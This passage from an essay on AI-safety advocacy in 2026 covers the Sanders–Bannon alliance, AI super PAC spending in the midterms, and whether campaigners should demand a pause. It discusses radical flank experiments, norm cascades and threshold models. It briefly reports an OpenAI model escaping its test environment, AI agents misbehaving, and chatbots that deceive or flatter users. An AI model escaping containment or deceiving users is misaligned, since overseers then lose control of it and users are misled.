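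On 15 September the Future of Life Institute took the alliance to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a public event that drew several hundred people (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists planned speakers including Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The list also included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, union leaders, and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

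Sanders and Bannon, who spoke one after the other, drew most of the attention. Both attacked the power of technology companies. Sanders called AI regulation "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders urged Trump to use a summit with President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Before turning to rules at home, Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party by denying it chips and access to American technology. The plans conflict because Beijing is less likely to accept treaty inspections from a government that is trying to cut off its access to technology.

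They also differed on who should act. Sanders has a bill with Casar, whereas Bannon said Congress would take too long and the restrictions would have to come through executive action. Bannon has some influence among Trump's supporters but had not persuaded Trump. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), published before the event, reported that Bannon blamed the technology companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate. An executive order would also be as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

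A hypothetical vote count shows what such an alliance can and cannot pass. Suppose 40 senators would vote for mandatory testing whatever else the bill contained. Another 12 would vote for testing but reject any bill that called for a treaty with China, and 11 more would vote for testing but reject any bill that tightened the chip controls. A bill on testing alone gets 63 votes, more than the 60 needed to end debate. Adding the treaty clause cuts that to 51, and adding the chip clause instead cuts it to 52. The alliance can therefore pass a measure that all its members support, but not if either wing adds its own favourite measure to the bill.

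Among the other speakers, Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted elected officials to prioritize safety as much as innovation. She cited Microsoft's agreement with teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data as an example of progress without Congress. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both AI and social media. She told Curi that "we don't trade lives" and that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

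Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event, perhaps partly because of it. The Republican leadership did not change its position. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that companies should be responsible for policing safety. The House did schedule a vote on a narrower bill to protect households from electricity price rises caused by data centres. Bannon's plan partly answers Johnson's point about China, because without American chips, China would find it harder to overtake an American industry that had slowed down.

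Cooperation can be awkward even among people who work for the same group. Spitfire News described a meeting of Humans First, a campaign against the AI industry, at which three organisers with backgrounds in left-wing activism spoke to a mostly liberal audience. A fourth organiser, Joe Allen, who had voted for Trump and been a correspondent for Bannon's podcast, sat in a back corner and did not speak. This arrangement lets each organiser address the people who trust them, but it means the audiences seldom meet.

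### The opposing coalition and the 2026 elections

The opponents of binding limits are a coalition too. Investors want returns, some developers dislike having to follow different state laws, libertarians distrust regulators, and officials in the Trump administration want to beat China. They share the policy core belief that regulating AI too much or too early is the greater danger. Frontier developers are divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, the industry's largest political network, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group in Public First, a rival network that supports regulation.

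Both networks use super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026) analyses official records and finds that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan, but he said that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

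Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules.

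Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as did the super PACs' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the AI industry's campaign against regulation.

The available totals combine AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, which have similar strategies and together spent $250 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, having spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Crypto groups may account for most of the losing money, since the AI groups had spent so little on contested races as of a week earlier. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*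 (White, 2026) adds that the super PACs won all the races that were safe for their candidates. A network that backs enough safe candidates can advertise a high success rate regardless of how it does in competitive races.

These results are poor evidence that voters want frontier AI rules. Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans would have lost even without AI money in their races. Leicht had warned before the elections that other political factors would obscure most of what the results could show about AI, and that Bores would probably lose simply because the field was crowded. Data centres were the issue that most clearly moved voters. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races.

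The elections may still make legislators less afraid. Sabatier and colleagues coined the term *devil shift* for people's tendency to overestimate their opponents' power and malice. Leicht described a possible Congress "paralysed by fear" of the industry's spending. A senator who watched that spending fail in November has less reason to expect that voting for mandatory testing will end their career, though the Bores race shows that $20 million can still transform a primary.

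### How broad the alliance should be

People who favour a broad alliance point out that few voters choose a candidate because of superintelligence, while many more care about electricity bills, jobs or their children. A campaign that includes those concerns can reward or punish legislators at elections. The Future of Life Institute followed this reasoning in Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign aimed at people who already felt the effects of AI. The campaign had a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

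Critics of this approach worry that the original aim will get lost, because each new ally brings a demand and legislators will meet the easiest ones first. As the last column of the table shows, Congress could satisfy much of the alliance by passing a law on children's chatbots, making data centres pay for their own power and tightening export controls, without setting any new limit on what frontier developers may build.

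Leicht expected opponents of regulation to try a deal of this kind. In early 2026 they wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws but had no popular bill to attach preemption to. Leicht thought a child-safety bill was their most promising option, because Republicans would readily support it and Democrats would not want to vote against it in an election year. Such a deal would give child-safety groups their law, but groups worried about catastrophe could lose the frontier AI laws in California and New York. Garcia's refusal to make that trade therefore helps the groups worried about catastrophe, but child-safety advocates who disagree with Garcia could still accept it.

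The alliance could also become attached to one party. Weingarten told Curi that she hoped "the Democratic politicians" would take up safety, and anger about data centres helped Democrats to win. If Republicans come to regard AI limits as a Democratic cause, a Republican president can veto them or reverse them later. The Republican Party has not settled its position, so there are still Republicans to work with. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a September debate at which conservatives were divided over regulation. Leicht expected Republicans such as Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida to attack the administration's record on AI in the next presidential primaries, which would keep the right debating the issue.

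Leicht's own advice falls between the two positions. Since negotiators may drop frontier safety measures that stand alone, advocates should build their safety goals into the popular provisions. In a child-safety bill, for instance, they could argue against age checks and for tests that detect whether a model deceives or flatters its users, since the same tendencies could be dangerous in a more powerful system. If advocates instead support any bill with "AI" in its title, they risk becoming known for favouring all regulation.

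This works well for testing, because an agency that learns to test chatbots for manipulation acquires staff and methods it can use on other dangers. It works much less well for a pause or a treaty, because provisions on child safety or electricity prices don't naturally include a limit on training runs. Supporters of either would still have to win the argument about superintelligence directly.

On the day of the Assembly, the progressive magazine *The American Prospect* published a more basic objection. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that mass panic is the worst setting for making policy, and ask why Congress should panic when the government could use existing laws. They also distrust the company leaders who had just called for a slowdown. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money very fast,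 so a slowdown might suit them financially, and that an agreement among the largest developers to slow down together could work as a cartel. When Anthropic's chief executive said that the public needed a "stake" in AI, Wimbish and Dayen took this as a request for taxpayers' money.

Relying on existing law has a large practical advantage because it needs no new votes in Congress. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and families can already sue over dangerous products. But the president appoints the commissioners, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. No general statute requires developers to obtain a licence or stay below a limit on computation. A company's warning can be true even if the company has a financial motive for giving it, and the British government's institute had recorded its own cases of AI agents misbehaving.

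Antitrust enforcement would cause more trouble inside the alliance. Progressives want the government to stop the largest companies from coordinating, while some people who fear a catastrophe would welcome an agreement among those companies to slow down. The declaration opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and undue company influence over the rules, so its signatories share much of the *Prospect*'s suspicion. The declaration does not settle whether competitors may jointly promise to pause.

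## Whether to demand more than can now be won

An advocate who thinks a pause in AI development is necessary, but expects Congress to pass nothing stronger than reporting rules, has to decide what to ask for in public. The advocate can promote a reporting bill and say openly that it is not enough. People worried about AI often argue as if they could only hide their wish for a pause or campaign for nothing else.

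### The case for moderate demands

The usual argument for asking only for what can pass starts with credibility. A legislator who thinks a pause is absurd may discount everything else its supporters say, including sound advice on incident reports. This was a bigger problem in 2023 than at the end of 2026, by which time members of Congress had proposed both licensing and a ban on superintelligence. Advocates who hide their views also take a risk, because an opponent who finds out can use this to question everything they have said.

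Moderates also want to keep their access to officials and companies, who prefer to meet people they find reasonable. However, congressional offices kept meeting with the Center for AI Policy even though its bill required permits for some AI systems. Pause campaigners might not get the same reception, because a permit is a milder demand than a pause.

Advocates also have limited political capital. A group that gets twenty minutes with a senator's staff can't press two bills properly, so it has good reason to spend the meeting on the one that might pass. It needn't hide that it would prefer a pause, since saying so takes one sentence.

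### Honesty about the larger aim

In an October 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture at the time, and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its real opinion. They had met many people who thought progress towards artificial general intelligence should ideally stop, but who judged this infeasible and publicly supported only what seemed achievable.

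Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every sentence is true, because it predictably leads listeners to false beliefs. They also think it fails as a strategy. Anyone who feels stuck in the Overton window, they write, should remember that "YOU ARE the Overton window". Politicians who hear few experts call for a stop conclude that few experts want one, and companies can then dismiss the experts who do as a fringe.

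One reader replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. This is a good defence of promoting a second-best bill, but not of hiding a preference for a stronger one, which was the essay's main target. Another reader doubted that most people at AI labs and safety funders privately wanted a stop. Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations, so nobody else can check how common the concealment was. If it was rare, much of the silence they complained about came from people who simply disagreed with them.

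A specialist in animal advocacy objected that social movements get nowhere without compromising and working inside institutions. But a campaigner can compromise over a bill without misleading anyone about the larger aim. Trade union negotiators routinely do this when they accept a smaller raise than they asked for.

Silence is harder to justify when an official asks directly. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then brought up jobs. As a reader of the essay recounts, Altman replied about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. Advocates can reasonably choose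 which bill to bring to a meeting, but a senator who asks them how dangerous AI is needs their actual estimate.

### The radical flank effect

One tactical argument for demanding more is that it makes smaller demands look reasonable. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the *radical flank effect*. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984 after studying the civil rights movement, whose moderate organisations received more donations as militant groups became prominent. It is hard to tell from such histories whether the radicals helped the moderates, since a group may also turn radical because the moderates are winning.

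In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one, in two online experiments with 1,116 and 1,656 American participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails. In the second experiment, which used climate groups, the radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year.

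| First group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both increases are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. People saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

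Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This matters for AI because most pause campaigners combine a radical demand with peaceful tactics. In the table, that combination gives slightly higher figures than a moderate demand with peaceful tactics, but if the experimental groups were of roughly equal size, both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the animal rights experiment, however, the radical demand cut support for the radical group itself from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger loss than its radical tactics caused.

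Simpson and colleagues note that their design may favour a helpful effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. Nobody tried to persuade participants that the moderates and radicals were the same people, as a political opponent would. The experiments also measured what people said they supported, not how legislators voted.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people in Britain invented newspaper articles about a campaign over sustainable food at a university, and 455 people in the United States invented articles about a campaign against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British study and reduced support for the radicals in the American one. Extreme tactics can also hurt the whole cause. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate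 School of Business, on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion, extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. The harm may be narrower for climate protest. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible but made people more concerned about climate change.

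No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a radical flank in AI campaigning. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 is on messaging. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that politicising AI made them less ready to mobilise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines whether nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, move the public more than talk of catastrophe.

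The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then to future catastrophe. The focus groups were not controlled experiments, and the message they supported was about safety guardrails. The results suggest an order for the argument but don't show whether a campaigner should end it by asking for audits or a pause.

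### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

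Elon Musk also signed, although he had incorporated xAI, his own AI company, two weeks earlier. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record. Bill Gates, Senator Mike Rounds and Geoffrey Hinton criticised the letter, though Hinton later signed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. Other critics thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing.

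No lab announced a pause. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected one, because company leaders who privately wanted to slow down felt trapped by competition. He said "no company can pause alone". Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but there is no sign that the letter was the reason.

The Future of Life Institute claims that the pause letter succeeded indirectly. In its autumn 2023 newsletter, the institute conceded that the pause "never materialized" and that competition had intensified, but credited the letter with starting the conversation about existential risk. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) goes further, saying the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) also credits it with sparking a global debate.

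The letter received coverage around the world and gave scientists who were already worried an easy way to say so. Its effect on policy is much less clear. The EU strengthened its draft AI Act that summer, but its governments had been discussing rules for general-purpose AI since 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming legislators at the same time. Hearings and summits would probably still have taken place in 2023 without the letter, though perhaps with less attention to extinction.

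### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's second large demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, was vaguer and attracted a broader group. The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

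Besides Hinton and Bengio, the early signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice; Steve Bannon; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They may not all have understood the demand the same way. The Future of Life Institute press release calls for a "prohibition", but quotes Russell saying this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

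It was easier to tell whether the letter's demand had been met than the statement's. The letter specified the labs, a period of six months and a model that others must not exceed, so by September 2023 it was clear that the demand had not been met. The statement named no actor and no deadline, which probably made it easier to sign for people who disagree on most other issues. But it gave legislators little to copy into a bill, since someone would still have to define superintelligence and decide what counts as scientific consensus.

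No government had adopted the prohibition by early December 2026. The statement's clearest effect was on the coalition, several of whose members, including Rice and Bannon, later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to ban superintelligence came eleven months after the statement. The statement may have made such a bill easier to propose, but the bill bans superintelligence permanently, while the statement would allow it once the two conditions were met. The bill also followed a summer of alarming incidents, so the order of events is weak evidence of what caused it.

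### PauseAI and its critics

PauseAI has built a permanent organisation around a demand that no government is ready to grant. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a binding international treaty to pause development of the most powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to keep such systems safe. It would support a better way of preventing catastrophe, but holds that a mass movement needs one clear demand rather than a list of policy options.

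PauseAI starts from the observation that legislators may agree with it in private but do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. Its volunteers therefore write to representatives, organise local groups and hold peaceful marches meant to show how many people support it rather than to cause disruption. It leaves most of the drafting of laws and treaties to others, such as MIRI. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than fifteen countries and had spent less than $600,000 in three years. A march it helped organise in London that February drew about 300 people, which is large for an AI safety protest but unlikely to worry a government.

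The radical flank experiments only weakly support this plan, because they found no reliable benefit from a radical demand without radical tactics. The plan's value depends more on whether PauseAI can organise enough voters to change what legislators do.

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, recalled AI safety experts in Berkeley saying in 2023 that a pause was all but impossible and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. Three years later, the former senator Mitt Romney was calling the risk of extinction from AI the "highest and most urgent national priority", and the White House had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. The experts were clearly too pessimistic about how fast opinion could move, but Elmore's examples do not show that demands for a pause moved it. The government acted against Fable because of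 the model's hacking abilities, and allowed it back on 1 July.

The most detailed criticism came from Leicht, who also wants policy on catastrophic risk. Responding to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill for a moratorium on data centres, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that an alliance of the populist left and right rarely wins 60 votes in the Senate, and that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, had made no progress.

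Leicht was more worried about what might pass. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and politicians want a victory before the next primaries, so they would probably enact an American pause first. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no influence. A campaign for a $15 minimum wage that wins $12 has still helped its supporters, but on Leicht's view, an American pause without a treaty could be worse than no pause at all.

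The Sanders and Casar bill gives this worry some support. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced AI in the United States until a new department had written safety rules. The bill would direct that department to pursue international agreements, but the American pause would start without them. Supporters can reply that the United States has most of the leading developers and can restrict chip exports, so a US pause would gain some time, though perhaps only the six months or so that Scher and colleagues estimated.

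Leicht also denied that the radical flank effect could work here, because the pause movement had no friendly moderates to benefit. Within hours of the data-centre bill's introduction, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected its premise, with insults such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht's description of Congress was fair at the time, but by the end of the year Senator Schiff had proposed licensing and a bipartisan group in the House had drafted the SAFE AI Act. Both proposals address the danger from frontier models with milder measures than a pause. The pause campaign may have helped to make them politically possible, but so did the Mythos model and the incidents of July.

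### Dividing the work

If moderate and radical groups each have advantages, a movement can use both. Some groups can demand the full measure and accept that few officials will meet with them, while others negotiate over the bill in committee. Each group can be honest, provided it asks for what it believes in. A group that demanded a ban it did not want, just to make an audit law look mild, would mislead the public as much as the silent moderates whom Leahy and Gabe criticise.

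The arrangement works best when the negotiators have a bill ready, because public alarm about superintelligence helps them little unless they can offer something milder than the radicals demand. The radicals also have to tolerate the milder bill. If they tell their supporters to oppose an audit law as a betrayal, legislators who back it lose votes on that side without gaining any on the other. The milder bill also has to be worth having, and supporters of a pause dispute this more often than supporters of a higher minimum wage would dispute the value of a smaller increase.

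Legislators and voters must also be able to tell moderate groups from radical ones. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates could strengthen the helpful effect by distancing themselves from the radicals, and that opponents could weaken or even reverse it by persuading people that the two are closely aligned. Opponents of AI rules could point out that many safety groups share funders and former colleagues.

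A week after the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This made the six-month pause look modest, but critics have since used the airstrike remark to portray people with much smaller demands as dangerous. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not calling for private violence. Critics often leave out that distinction, and a moderate who has to explain it in a meeting has less time to discuss their own proposal.

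A radical demand also helps anyone else who offers a more moderate proposal, and that may be the industry. Leahy and Gabe complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the company's Responsible Scaling Policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, a research group that promoted such policies, called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The contrast with a moratorium made a voluntary promise look like the sensible compromise, while campaigners would have wanted a binding law to be seen that way.

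Legislators can also use the contrast between a pause and their own proposals. Leicht expected some to condemn the pause to show, with little effort, that their proposals were not hostile to technology. This could help a testing bill if its sponsor wins over cautious colleagues by attacking the pause, but it does harm if legislators attack the pause instead of proposing anything.

Moderate groups therefore need a response ready before a radical bill appears. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach. A group can give that response honestly only if its leaders think the ban goes too far. Leaders who privately want a ban can still say they are working on a different bill because it has a better chance of passing.

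## Norm change and moral mobilisation

Campaigners can also try to change what people regard as acceptable, so that legislators have to justify voting against limits on AI rather than for them. A *norm* is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. One norm is that armies should not shoot medics, and other countries condemn an army that does.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, gave the best-known account of how norms spread between countries. They look for evidence of a norm in the reasons people give for their actions, because people don't justify breaking a standard they don't know about. In the 1990s the United States insisted on keeping landmines in South Korea but went to some trouble to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign that it recognised a new norm against landmines, even though it had not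 changed its behaviour.

### The life cycle of a norm

In the first stage, *emergence*, a few committed people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Dunant had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. New norms nearly always compete with old ones, so entrepreneurs may have to behave improperly by the standards of their time, as British suffragettes did when they broke windows and went on hunger strike.

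A norm reaches a *tipping point* when enough governments accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Adoption by *critical states*, those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose, counts for more than adoption by others.

A *cascade* follows the tipping point, in which governments adopt the norm even without much pressure at home. They do so because they want other countries to see them as legitimate, they dislike standing out, and their leaders want to be well thought of. In the final stage, *internalisation*, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit. Professional training helps, since doctors and soldiers learn their profession's values along with its techniques.

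Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York, and 1930, an average of about one every four years. Some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars cannot explain why norms tip or predict when one will. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence therefore cannot tell from the theory whether they are close to success or decades away.

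### Why change can be sudden

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, offered an explanation of why a group's behaviour may barely change for years and then change all at once. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 researchers at AI companies deciding whether to call publicly for a pause.

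Suppose that in a group of 100 researchers, one will speak even if nobody else does, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to one who waits for 99. The first researcher speaks, which prompts the second. Those two prompt the third, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

Suppose the researcher who needed one colleague to speak out first needs two instead. The first person still speaks, but nobody else will follow just one person, so the total stays at one. A newspaper would report a staff revolt in the first case and a lone malcontent in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

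Two of the researchers now wait for two colleagues to speak before joining them. A campaign could restart the cascade by persuading either one to join after a single colleague. If it instead persuaded the 49 most reluctant researchers to join after 50 colleagues rather than 51 or more, still only one person would speak.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has acted by step *t*. Then

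*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. If they form a bell curve around an average of 25 percent, a standard deviation of 12 points leaves only about 4 percent of the group acting. With a standard deviation of 13 points, nearly everyone acts, because there are slightly more people at the bold end to get things started. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, point out that a group can also be eager to act and do nothing because nobody will go first.

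Under the model, results are a poor guide to opinion. A petition that stalls at three signatures might have reached thousands with one more, or might never have got past three. Real thresholds are also harder to specify than in the model, since a junior engineer may care much more about whether a manager has signed than about how many others have.

### Hidden preferences

People with high thresholds may keep quiet about what they want. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*: publicly supporting or tolerating something one privately dislikes. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people hide their dislike of a government while its opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can then lead some of them to oppose the government openly, which encourages others to join them, and a government that seemed secure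 can collapse.

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, uses this to explain why the revolutions surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Each person could see that others were obedient but not that they were unhappy. In an interview with the political scientist Mounk, Kuran adds that people dislike hiding their preferences, some more than others, which gives them a reason to stop as soon as it seems safe.

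The general public seems to hide little of what it thinks about AI policy, since majorities already tell pollsters they want strict rules. Hidden preferences are more plausible among people with something to lose, such as company employees and legislators who depend on donors. Leahy and Gabe said that many experts privately wanted a stop. If they do, support could grow very quickly once a few respected people speak out.

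However, Kuran's theory is hard to use for forecasting. A movement with many silent supporters looks the same from outside as one with hardly any, and campaigners will be tempted to assume they have many. Private interviews and anonymous surveys would help distinguish the two, particularly if researchers asked the same people for their public and private views. People may also hide enthusiasm for AI from friends who disapprove of it.

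### How large a committed minority needs to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30, let each group form a convention, and then tried to overturn it. In each round, group members were paired at random. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw what other pairs chose, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

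The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each with two groups. The minority made up less than 25 percent of one group and at least 25 percent of the other.

| Committed minority | Other members using the new name by the end |
|---|---|
| Below 25 percent (five groups) | 6 percent on average |
| 25 to 27 percent | 72 to 100 percent, depending on the group |
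| 31 percent | 100 percent |

The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues say that the 25 percent critical mass campaigners like to quote is not universal. Earlier theories and case studies put it anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. In Centola and colleagues' own model, it depends on how many past encounters people remember, and it rises slightly if people are biased towards the existing convention.

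The experiment also left out most of what makes AI policy difficult. Participants did not care which name won, while AI companies have billions of dollars invested in developing larger models. The confederates were ordinary members of the group, but they never gave up, whereas most people who favour a pause rarely mention it. A poll that finds 64 percent support for a ban therefore does not show that 64 percent of people are as committed as the confederates were. The experiment is good evidence that a persistent minority can overturn a convention people follow mainly because others do, but companies train larger models only partly because others do.

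### How moral mobilisation works

Moral mobilisation means organising people around the claim that a practice is wrong, so that allowing it becomes politically damaging for those in power.

Moral mobilisation begins when campaigners name a wrong and a victim. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", which suggested a comparison with the circumcision of boys, whereas "mutilation" described an injury. Norms against smoking became stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke harmed bystanders as well as smokers.

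The campaign then says who is responsible, because outrage without a target does not move legislators. It also makes a simple demand, usually a prohibition. "Ban landmines" fits on a placard, and anyone can tell whether a government has done it. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms tend to do better than complicated ones.

Finally, it gives decision-makers more to lose by refusing. People who think a practice is wrong are more likely to change their vote over it, which makes the issue more salient. In the earlier example, a legislator who backed a ban on superintelligence gained a net one vote per hundred. If moral conviction led another four supporters of the ban per hundred voters to change their vote, the net gain would be five per hundred, even with no change in the polls. Employees can also penalise refusal by resigning or declining to work on a project.

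According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, campaigns spread most easily across cultures when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and a short causal chain links the act to the injury. Campaigns for legal equality also spread well. This would explain why the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded internationally while the temperance movement, led by many of the same people, did not.

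Others doubt that the nature of a harm determines whether a norm against it takes hold. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that armies still use. In Price's account, the taboo took hold partly because people already associated chemical weapons with poison, which earlier rules had banned.

### The landmine ban

Landmines were very well suited to a moral campaign because they went on maiming farmers and children long after a war had ended, and a photograph could show how the weapon had caused the injury. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

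Governments first discussed anti-personnel landmines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any member can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a complete ban in Ottawa at the end of 1997, outside the CCW. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and stayed out when the others refused.

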